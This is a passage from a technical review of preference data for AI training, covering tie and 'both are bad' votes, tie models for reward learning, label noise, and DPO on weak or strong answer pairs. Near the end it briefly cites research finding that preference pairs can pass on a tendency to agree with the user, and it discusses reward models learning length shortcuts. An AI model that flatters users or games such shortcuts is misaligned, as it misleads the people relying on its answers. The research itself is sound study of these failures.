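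According to the same analysis, dropping ties makes models seem easier to distinguish than they are. This is compatible with the gains that Tang and colleagues found, because tie votes can be useless for updating ratings and still show how often people see no winner.

Tang and colleagues seem to have pooled "both are bad" votes with ties. They describe only three outcomes (win, loss and draw) and don't mention the "both are bad" button. Their draw rate of 30% to 40% would be surprisingly high for ties alone, which made up 18.7% of the votes in the earlier log. Ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 35.7% of that log, which is in the middle of their range.

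If so, their draws include pairs of good answers to easy questions and pairs of bad answers to hard ones. Suppose 25% of votes on easy questions are ties and 10% are "both are bad," while on hard questions 12% are ties and 23% are "both are bad." The combined rate is 35% for easy and hard questions alike, so difficulty would seem to have no effect, even though it changes the rate of each kind of vote a lot.

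The earlier log suggests that ties and "both are bad" votes move in opposite directions as prompts get easier. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, 14.7% of votes were "both are bad," compared with 17.2% for English prompts in general. The extra draws that Tang and colleagues found on very easy questions are therefore probably ordinary ties. Their explanation, that both models succeed, can't apply to votes that reject both answers. Their experiment also doesn't show which kind of draw made the ratings worse. Rerunning it while ignoring only the ties, and then only the rejections, would answer that.

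A "both are bad" vote is best read as a judgment that neither answer to one prompt met one voter's standard at the time. It doesn't show that the answers were equally bad. The frequency of these votes also doesn't show how close two models are in ability, since two equally able models may rarely receive them if both are good, and a strong and a weak model may often receive them on questions that neither can handle.

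### Other sets of buttons

Some newer comparison tools separate these cases. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival to Chatbot Arena that replaces the tie button with "both good" and "both bad." The two kinds of tie can't be pooled by accident, but there is no obvious button for two mediocre answers. NVIDIA offers five options, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle. It also has a button for marking both outputs as bad and one for skipping the pair, which gives people who can't judge a pair an alternative to calling it bad.

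The company Atla left the "both are bad" button out of Judge Arena, where people compare AI models that grade other models' answers. In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for one because the models were "horrible." Another user gave the example of two AI judges that award 4 or 5 out of 5 to an answer that deserves a 2. A member of Atla's staff replied that A, B and tie already cover every possibility, and that adding "both bad" could lead to adding "both good" and "both mediocre" too.

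That is true of the comparison, since either one judge is better or the two are equal. But the users were asking for a way to report how good the judges were in absolute terms. If one judge gives the poor answer a 4 and the other gives it a 5, the first is closer to the truth and should win the comparison, even though a developer wouldn't want to use either.

Chen and colleagues recommend asking, for every pair, both which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable. A voter could then report that B is better and that both are bad, which Chatbot Arena's four buttons don't allow.

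## Reward models trained with and without tie labels

Chatbot Arena's early ratings counted a tie as half a win for each model. Developers who train reward models can do the same with tied answers, drop the ties, or use a formula that predicts how often labelers will declare a tie. If the form had no tie button, labelers had to record near-ties as wins for one answer.

### Two formulas for ties

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds one number, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

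P(A wins) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + k · exp(r_B))

P(B wins) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + k · exp(r_A))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If k is 1, there are no ties and the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. For larger k, one interpretation is that labelers perceive the gap with random error and declare a tie unless the perceived gap is larger than log k. When k is 2, that threshold is 0.69, and two equal answers tie a third of the time.

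Suppose A's true score is one point above B's and k is 2. A then wins 57.6% of comparisons, 26.9% are ties, and B wins 15.5%. If labelers have to choose and break ties at random, A wins 71%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives a score gap of log(0.71/0.29), or 0.90, instead of the true 1. If labelers can declare ties but the developer discards them, A wins 79% of the remaining comparisons and the fitted gap is 1.31.

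Davidson's model, from 1970, gives ties their own term, with a number v that controls how common they are:

P(tie) = v · √(exp(r_A) · exp(r_B)) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + v · √(exp(r_A) · exp(r_B)))

It divides the remaining probability between A and B exactly as Bradley–Terry would. Dropping ties therefore leaves the inferred gap unchanged. With v at 1, equal answers again tie a third of the time, so the two models are easy to compare at a true gap of 1:

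| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Inferred gap, ties broken at random | Inferred gap, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, k = 2 | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Davidson, v = 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Ties also persist at larger gaps in Davidson's model. At a gap of 3, it predicts 18% ties, compared with 7% for Rao–Kupper.

In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. For the same gap, two excellent answers are as likely to tie as two terrible ones, and the tie has the same effect on their scores. A tie model can therefore improve estimates of the gap, but it gives no information about how good or bad the answers are.

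### The bias from forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how much forced choices distort the gap if labelers really follow the Rao–Kupper model and break ties at random. If d is the true gap,

inferred gap = d + log[(2k + (1 + k²)e^(−d)) / (1 + k² + 2k·e^(−d))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the gap shrinks but never reverses. It shrinks by at most 0.22 points if k is 2 and 0.96 if k is 5. Small gaps shrink by the largest percentage. With k at 2, very small gaps shrink by 11%, but a gap of 4 shrinks by only 5%. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, a developer could compensate by lowering β, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but uneven shrinkage is harder to undo.

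A Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.90 correctly predicts that 71% of forced choices will favor A. The gap is too small only if the scores are supposed to mean what they mean in a Rao–Kupper model.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for data without ties. At each training step, their algorithm calculates the true gap that would have shrunk to the reward model's current gap, and uses this larger number in the ordinary loss. If implemented as written, this correction seems to move the scores in the wrong direction. In the example above, training would stop when the larger number reached 0.90, when the reward model's gap would be only 0.80. To recover the true gap of 1, the algorithm would have to shrink the model's gap before calculating the loss.

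The correction nevertheless did well in a test using DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. With a very small model, accuracy on test comparisons rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with k = 5. But the bias never changes which answer scores higher, so removing it wouldn't by itself make a well-fitted model more accurate. All four reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of about 240 pairs. If so, the seven-point difference could be due to chance. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons they decided.

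In a simulation with known rewards, a reward model trained with the tie formula estimated gaps more accurately than one trained on forced choices, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 points on average.

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels, so they asked two language models whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were "equally good." One model labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and the other labeled 3,553. Because the question mentioned only equally good answers, pairs of equally bad ones may not have been counted as ties. The researchers then trained chatbots on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, using either the tie formula or ordinary DPO with the original labels. The tie formula's advantage grew as the share of ties rose to 100%.

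Training on ties alone should leave a DPO model unchanged, because its implied scores start out equal for every answer, which is already the best fit to a tie. The last comparison then shows that an untrained model beat one trained on forced labels for near-ties. This is evidence that such labels can make a model worse, but not that the model learned anything from the ties.

### Ties as half a win

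A simpler method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and gives a tie a target probability of 50%, as Christiano and colleagues did with robot clips in 2017. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends this to finer labels. For example, "slightly better" could have a target of 75% if the instructions define it to mean that three in four people would prefer that answer.

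They assume that labels are right on average. If 71% of people prefer A, the targets for many labels on that pair must average 71%, whether or not the form offers a tie option. The Rao–Kupper example fits this assumption, since 57.6% wins plus half of the 26.9% ties make 71%. The method therefore infers a gap of 0.90. Liu, Ge and Zhu would call this estimate biased, but it is correct under this assumption.

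Finer labels don't change the average target, but they vary less around it. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that this makes a reward model less prone to fitting noise. They also argue that the Rao–Kupper model is unnecessarily complicated for this purpose, because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties and the Rao–Kupper model adds a parameter, k, to tune.

To test the method, they had a large reward model score about 77,000 pairs of answers, converted the scores into probabilities, and drew labels from these. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark:

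| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding tie labels raised the reward models' accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, which was most of the gain from using exact probabilities. On new pairs from the same data set, adding ties raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

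These tie labels were unrealistically helpful. If the probability of preferring A was 71%, the simulated labeler chose A 42% of the time, declared a tie 58% of the time, and never mistakenly chose B. In the Rao–Kupper example, labelers still choose B 15.5% of the time. Compared with forced choices, the simulated ties reduce the variance of the labels by 70%, while the Rao–Kupper ties reduce it by only a third. Human tie labels would probably help less than this experiment suggests.

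A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. These are the results for Gemma:

| Share of ties | Loss | Accuracy, same data set | Accuracy, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.48 | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.61 | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Tie labels barely changed how often the reward model picked the right answer, but greatly changed its confidence. Without ties, it was right 94% of the time, but its loss was more than nine times the 0.69 it would have had by predicting 50% for every pair. It was trained only on decisive labels, mostly from clear pairs, and learned to predict huge score gaps for all pairs. When trained only on ties, it gave every answer about the same score.

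Accuracy barely fell when 75% of the labels were ties, which left only 8,192 decisive labels. That many decisive labels might have been enough without the ties, but none of the five mixtures used them alone. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.6% without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% with 25% to 75% ties, so adding ties did not consistently improve it.

### Random flips and real near-ties

A labeler who hits the wrong button on an easy pair and a labeler who guesses on a close one both produce unreliable labels, but the consequences differ. If a share f of all labels flips at random, a preference of p becomes

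0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5).

| Labels flipped | A 90% preference becomes | Inferred gap | A 55% preference becomes | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 51% | 0.04 |

Most labels still favor the better answer until half of them are flipped. A reward model with enough data will therefore become less confident long before it reverses any ranking. But detecting a slight preference takes about six times as many labels when 30% are flipped as when none are, and 25 times as many at 40%.

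In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped a growing share of the labels in four data sets, including HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They report that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. As the share grew, the models' predicted probabilities gathered around 50%.

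Accuracy did not hold up well in every case. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, with the lowest figure coming from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. For a model whose best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Predictions also moved toward 50% faster on HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena votes than on the other two sets, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that the HH-RLHF labels were already noisier.

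Flipping labels improved one measure, calibration error, which is the average difference between the probability a model assigns to being right and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, the fourth data set, calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped. The reward model had been overconfident and the noise happened to correct this, so good calibration is not evidence of good labels.

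If 30% of pairs are near-ties and labelers judge the rest carefully, the labels on the rest still reflect the full difference in quality between the behaviors in each pair. As with the robot clips, a wrong label on a near-tie also matters less than one on a clear pair.

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) used 16,384 training examples, in each of which a labeler compared two actions with known rewards. To simulate ambiguous preferences, they replaced the preference probability on 10% to 80% of the examples with a random number between 40% and 60%. They then measured regret, the reward lost by choosing the action that the trained model scored higher instead of the better one. Regret rose with the share of replaced preferences and varied more from run to run.

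The replacement numbers average 50% whichever action is better, so these labels are coin flips. Replacing 80% of the labels with coin flips is the same as flipping 40% of them, which is the upper end of the range where accuracy held up for Shen and colleagues. The actions kept their original rewards, and the researchers measured regret on clean data. The simulation therefore shows the harm from guessing on pairs that really differ, rather than the effect of pairs that are nearly equal.

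Luo and colleagues also prove a tighter limit on regret when preferences are clear. Without any assumption about clarity, the limit is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the scores. If the best action is nearly always far ahead, small scoring errors rarely change which action scores highest, and the limit is roughly proportional to the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, these quantities are 0.1 and about 0.001.

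### Comparing the remedies

Developers can discard unreliable labels, reverse those that look wrong, soften them into probabilities, or train the model to give clear pairs larger score differences. Each method requires a way to find the unreliable labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and, for each pair, averaged the predicted score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For about a quarter of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

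In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently. The labeler chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average gap was −5.86. In another, both answers to a request for a running routine were short questions about what the user wanted, and the gap was 0.003.

The researchers then sorted the data by this gap, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Training on the lowest two tenths gave accuracy below chance, and training on the next two gave about 50%. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth made that data about as useful as ordinary data. In a separate set, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16% of pairs in the group with the lowest gap, 54% in the group nearest zero and 96% in the highest group.

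They used the gaps in several ways. The margin method is a continuous version of the one Meta used for Llama 2. The soft-label method converts the average gap into a target probability, so the running pair gets almost exactly 50% and the label on the studying pair is almost completely reversed. The table shows how often chatbots trained with each method won and lost against one trained in the standard way, in 100 comparisons judged by GPT-4:

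| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 22 wins, 6 losses | 21 wins, 21 losses | 65 wins, 25 losses |
| Reversing suspect labels | 66 wins, 10 losses | 20 wins, 20 losses | 53 wins, 42 losses |
| Reversing, then margins | 59 wins, 6 losses | 28 wins, 16 losses | 67 wins, 25 losses |
| Soft labels | 69 wins, 7 losses | 24 wins, 16 losses | 64 wins, 28 losses |

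Soft labels did well on all three tasks. Reversing labels helped mainly with harmlessness, and margins mainly with summaries, where Wang and colleagues say the labels were less noisy. The large gains on harmlessness fit the idea that labels on harmful requests are especially unreliable. But labelers in HH-RLHF often preferred opposite kinds of answers when judging helpfulness and harm, so some labels that seem wrong by one criterion may be correct by the other.

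On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, all four methods beat the standard one, with win rates between 52% and 55%. All four also produced longer answers, which may have influenced the AI judge.

The simplest remedy is to filter out close pairs. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta asked Llama 3's labelers to rate their preferences on four levels of strength but trained only on the two strongest. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, instead drop pairs whose two responses get similar scores from a first reward model. They argue that a single label poorly represents the true split in preferences on a close pair, and that collecting enough labels would cost too much. Estimating a preference split between 30% and 70% to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required.

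GPT-4's judgments supported Lin and colleagues' way of finding close pairs. When GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each, it gave the same answer every time for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but for less than 40% of those in the fifth with the smallest. Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained with them. One of their measures, "calibrated accuracy," is the accuracy implied by a reward model's own scores. Training on clear pairs alone could raise this measure just by making the model overconfident, as Gemma was when trained without ties.

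Their filter also ignores the direction of the gap. The pair with "That's a tough one" has a large gap, so the filter would probably keep its bad label and drop the harmless running pair. Similar wording isn't necessarily a reason to discard a pair, either. Shen and colleagues found that training only on pairs with clearly dissimilar texts, while keeping the number of pairs the same, often helped their smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

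None of these studies compares all the remedies on the same data, but the results favor softening doubtful labels over discarding them, because a 50% target trains the reward model to give the two behaviors similar scores. Tie labels have the same effect and come directly from people, whereas soft labels derived from reward models can only reflect what those models learned from the original labels.

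### When the errors all point the same way

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not habits that labelers share. Suppose labelers choose the longer answer 60% of the time when two answers have equally good or equally bad content. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels will score the longer answer 0.41 higher, and more labels will only make this estimate more precise. The bias formula of Liu, Ge and Zhu no longer applies, because it assumes that labelers break ties at random. The labels also no longer meet the requirement of Liu, Pan and colleagues that they be right on average.

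A reward model is most likely to pick up such a shortcut from close pairs, where length may be the only thing that predicts the label. Suppose half the data are clear pairs, in which the better answer wins 90% of the time whatever its length, and half are pairs with equal content, in which the longer answer wins 60% of the time. If the reward model can score only quality and length, the best fit gives the longer answer an advantage of 0.30 points. The clear pairs reduce this advantage but don't remove it. After training on this reward with β at 0.1, a language model that initially gave two equally bad answers equally often would give the longer one about 95% of the time.

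If labelers had declared a tie on every pair with equal content, the longer answer's advantage would be zero. A tie between a long answer and a short one is direct evidence that length doesn't matter. Dropping these pairs would also work in this example, but only because length was unrelated to quality in the clear pairs. If better answers tend to be longer, a reward model trained only on clear pairs may learn to reward length itself, with no ties to correct it. Soft labels don't solve the problem either, since ten reward models trained on labelers' habit of choosing the longer answer will all learn it. A tie button helps only if labelers use it.

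Some shortcuts come from the language model a reward model is built on rather than from labelers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly favored answers from the language model they were built on, or from related models, regardless of which preference data they had been trained on. When two answers are equally poor, this bias could decide which one scores higher.

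Consistent errors can also reverse the ranking, which random flips at rates below 50% don't do. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on flipped preferences. The worst of these scored 6.1% on their benchmark, where guessing gives about 25% on most parts. When they used it to train a language model, the language model's average score on other tests fell from 54.1 to 38.0. Most reward models trained on ordinary labels from the same source raised the language model's average to about 60.

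### A test with several correct answers

*RewardBench 2* includes a test of whether reward models give similar scores to equally good answers. The test has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same, and both well above any wrong answer.

The test score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between the lowest correct score and the highest incorrect score must be larger than the range of scores among the correct answers. Suppose three correct answers score 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, and the best incorrect answer scores 1.5. The margin is 1.5 and the range is 1.0, so the reward model meets both conditions. If the correct answers scored 6.0, 4.5 and 3.0, the range would be 3.0 and the model would fail the second condition. Training a chatbot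 with a model that fails this condition could push the chatbot harder toward one correct answer than away from the incorrect ones.

| Model | Ties | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| PGRM, from Databricks | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Malik and colleagues' own 70B reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
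| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The model with the best overall score was nine points behind the leader on ties, so recognizing better answers and treating equal ones equally are partly separate skills. Training data can make a large difference to scores on ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B on two collections of comparisons. The best models trained on just one of the collections scored 62.4 and 56.0 on ties, and the best model trained on both scored 87.6.

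A reward model's ties score correlated less with how well it picked the best of 16 answers on other tasks than its score for spotting factual errors did. Malik and colleagues point out that those tasks don't directly test how a model handles ties.

The test covers equally correct answers but not equally wrong ones. Only the highest-scoring wrong answer counts toward the margin, so a reward model could score the wrong answers "brown" at 1.5 and "pink" at −6 without losing any points. Reversing the second condition would test equally wrong answers, by requiring the range of their scores to be smaller than the margin separating them from the correct ones.

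## Training on two poor answers or two good answers with the same gap

Researchers have used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, to test whether training on two good answers improves a model more than training on two poor ones with the same gap in quality. Almost all of these tests used an AI model or a simple rule, rather than human labels, to decide which answer was better.

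### The DPO loss

Let w be the chosen answer in a pair and l the rejected one. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]).

Here π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and π_ref is its probability before training. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed.

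Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1. The loss falls to 0.52 if the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one 25 times less likely, but also if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, training can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. If both become less likely, some other answers must become more likely, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

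### Raising the level at a fixed gap

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, compared training on pairs of answers with similar score gaps but different overall scores. They trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate good answers but not yet trained on preferences. For each instruction, they took four answers from this model and four from other open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored every answer from 0 to 9.

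The researchers sorted the pairs into three groups by whether the chosen answer scored at least 8, exactly 7, or at most 6. They kept the distribution of score gaps the same in each group, so a pair scored 9 and 7 in one might correspond to a pair scored 3 and 1 in another. After DPO on 30,000 pairs, the model trained on the high-scoring group did 9.35 points better across six benchmarks than the model trained on the low-scoring group. The difference was 17.1 points on Arena-Hard and 9.22 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. AI judges score both benchmarks. The high-scoring group also did best when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assigned the scores.

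The low-scoring group probably contained few pairs that a person would have called "both bad." The model's own answers scored 6.69 on average, so a chosen answer that scored 6 was only slightly worse than its average answer. In an alternative scoring prompt that defined the scale, a 6 was a "strong response with minor room for improvement."

A developer would gain less than 9.35 points by dropping low-scoring pairs, because that figure is the difference between the best group and the worst. When He and colleagues required high scores as well as moderate gaps, the average rose from 42.6 to 44.0.

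Some of the difference may come from the instructions. He and colleagues matched the gaps but don't mention matching the instructions, and a confusing instruction can lead to two poor answers. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sampled several answers to each of 1,500 instructions and found that both the best and the worst answers scored lower when the instruction was poor. They also had GPT-4o rewrite weak instructions before sampling the answers. This raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval after DPO from 11.9% to 18.8%, while filtering the original data by reward score lowered it to 9.0%. Rewriting the instructions behind poor pairs may therefore work better than discarding the pairs.

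Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also varied the gap and the level separately. They trained the same Tulu model, but a Skywork reward model scored the answers. As with other reward models, only the differences between scores matter:

| Pairs | Average score of chosen answer | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
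| Low level, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| High level, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Low level, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

At a similar gap, pairs of better answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen answers stayed the same, widening the gap with worse rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Most of the benefit of better pairs therefore seems to come from the chosen answer.

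Even the low-level pairs with a small gap helped a lot on this benchmark, since the model had scored only 12.7 before training. They helped less with other skills. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, training on these pairs lowered the score from 74.3 to 72.3, while training on the high-level pairs with a large gap raised it to 76.9.

### Does the chosen answer set a ceiling?

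Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. They prove that if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws, the model that minimizes the loss gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β),

where π_w(y) and π_l(y) are the answer's frequencies among the chosen and the rejected answers. The model moves toward answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the trained model simply reproduces the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect answers much better than those.

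With other settings, the same formula predicts that training on two poor answers can improve a model. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, while 40% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones are correct. Imitating the chosen answers would lower the model's accuracy to 40%. According to the formula, DPO would raise it from 50% to 61% if β is 1 and to 99% if β is 0.1. If 40% of the rejected answers were correct too, accuracy would stay at 50%.

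Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't make an excellent answer more likely if it never appears in the data. The proof relies on the assumption that each answer's score can be adjusted separately, but training a real network changes its behavior on many answers at once. The network may learn from two wrong solutions that careful arithmetic is better, and then apply this to a solution it has never seen. Whether that happens is an empirical question.

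### Gains from weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than its own. They first tested this by counting bold section headings, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 times per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using three headings in both answers left it at 6.1. DPO can thus move a model far beyond both examples, which is useful for accuracy but risky for a feature where more is not always better.

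The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model as in the experiments of He and Pan, on answers from much smaller models. Nobody judged these answers. The larger of two small models always supplied the chosen answer and the smaller one the rejected answer. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, math, coding and other skills:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own score | Trained model's score |
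|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The original data had answers from much stronger models, judged by GPT-4o, but training on it worked no better than training on the best weak pairs. The 1.5B result is the clearest evidence against a strict ceiling, because the chosen answers came from a model more than 11 points worse than the one they improved.

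These answers were weak by the trained model's standards, but many were perfectly usable. GPT-4o gave the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data. Yao and colleagues came closer to testing pairs of bad answers by using only wrong ones, like the routes of length 8 and 11. Language models trained to prefer the less wrong answer made smaller errors and sometimes answered correctly. The AI-generated labels were at most 20.9% more accurate than guessing, so the method evidently works even when many labels are wrong.

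Developers used this idea to train *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model. They paired answers that were no longer good enough to imitate with even worse ones.

### The size and reliability of the gap

The two sets of results are mostly consistent. Pairs of poor answers can improve a model, though pairs of better answers can improve it more. In a further test with 21 combinations of Qwen models, Geng and colleagues found that training on chosen answers from the 1.5B model gave a smaller gain than the quality gap predicted. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better answers added little. The low-scoring chosen answers in He's experiment were typically below that level, which may partly explain why they did so much worse.

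Pan and colleagues found that the size of the gap made little difference, while Geng and colleagues found that gains rose steadily with it until the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. The reliability of the labels could explain this disagreement. Pan's reward model ordered every pair individually, so by its own scores the chosen answer was always better. Geng and colleagues always chose the larger model's answer, even when the smaller model had written a better one, so a larger average gap also meant more accurate labels. For example, if the gap between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of one point, only 54% of the labels will be correct when the average gap is 0.1, compared with 71% when it is 0.55.

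In their best data set, the model-size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead changed the result only from 63.4 to 62.9. But the rule can fail. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained two Llama models on answers from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. When they always chose the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, the Llama models got worse on six of eight measures. A reward model agreed with that order only about 70% of the time. The smaller Llama's AlpacaEval win rate was 14.2% before training, 10.3% after training with Gemma's answer always chosen, and 20.0% after training on the same answers with the reward model's labels.

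Disagreement of this size is common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five public DPO data sets with a reward model. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, either the label or the reward model could be wrong.

Wrong labels weren't the only problem with always choosing Gemma. Its answers also differed in style, for instance by using more emojis, and the trained models picked this up. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe the problem with a formula. If the model that writes the chosen answers shows some feature with frequency p_c, and the one that writes the rejected answers shows it with frequency p_r, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

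1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, a preference for bullet points predicts 75% of the labels. More data from the same two models won't help, because the new pairs would reinforce the same shortcut.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, on answers from several such fixed pairs of models. Its average on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points, while data from many models with an AI judge raised it by 4.80. Drawing the answers from more models helped somewhat, even without a judge. However, Geng and colleagues improved the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT by 5.0 points with a fixed pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such pairs can also pass on an unwanted tendency to agree with the user.

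An experiment by He and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They used high-scoring answers from other models as the chosen answers and low-scoring answers from the model itself as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9, although the pairs should have been excellent judging by quality and gap. When either source could supply the chosen answer, the average rose to 29.4. The researchers suggest that the model trained on the first set of pairs learned superficial differences between the sources, and that training also suppressed its own way of writing.

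### When two answers are too similar

Two of the 21 Qwen combinations, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. In each case, training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect this does the most damage when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this fall in the probability of chosen answers, which they call likelihood displacement. In the simplest experiment, a model read a statement and said in one word whether it agreed. The researchers first trained it to give the preferred word, then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

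| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes," which is harmless. But when they meant nearly the same thing, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning.

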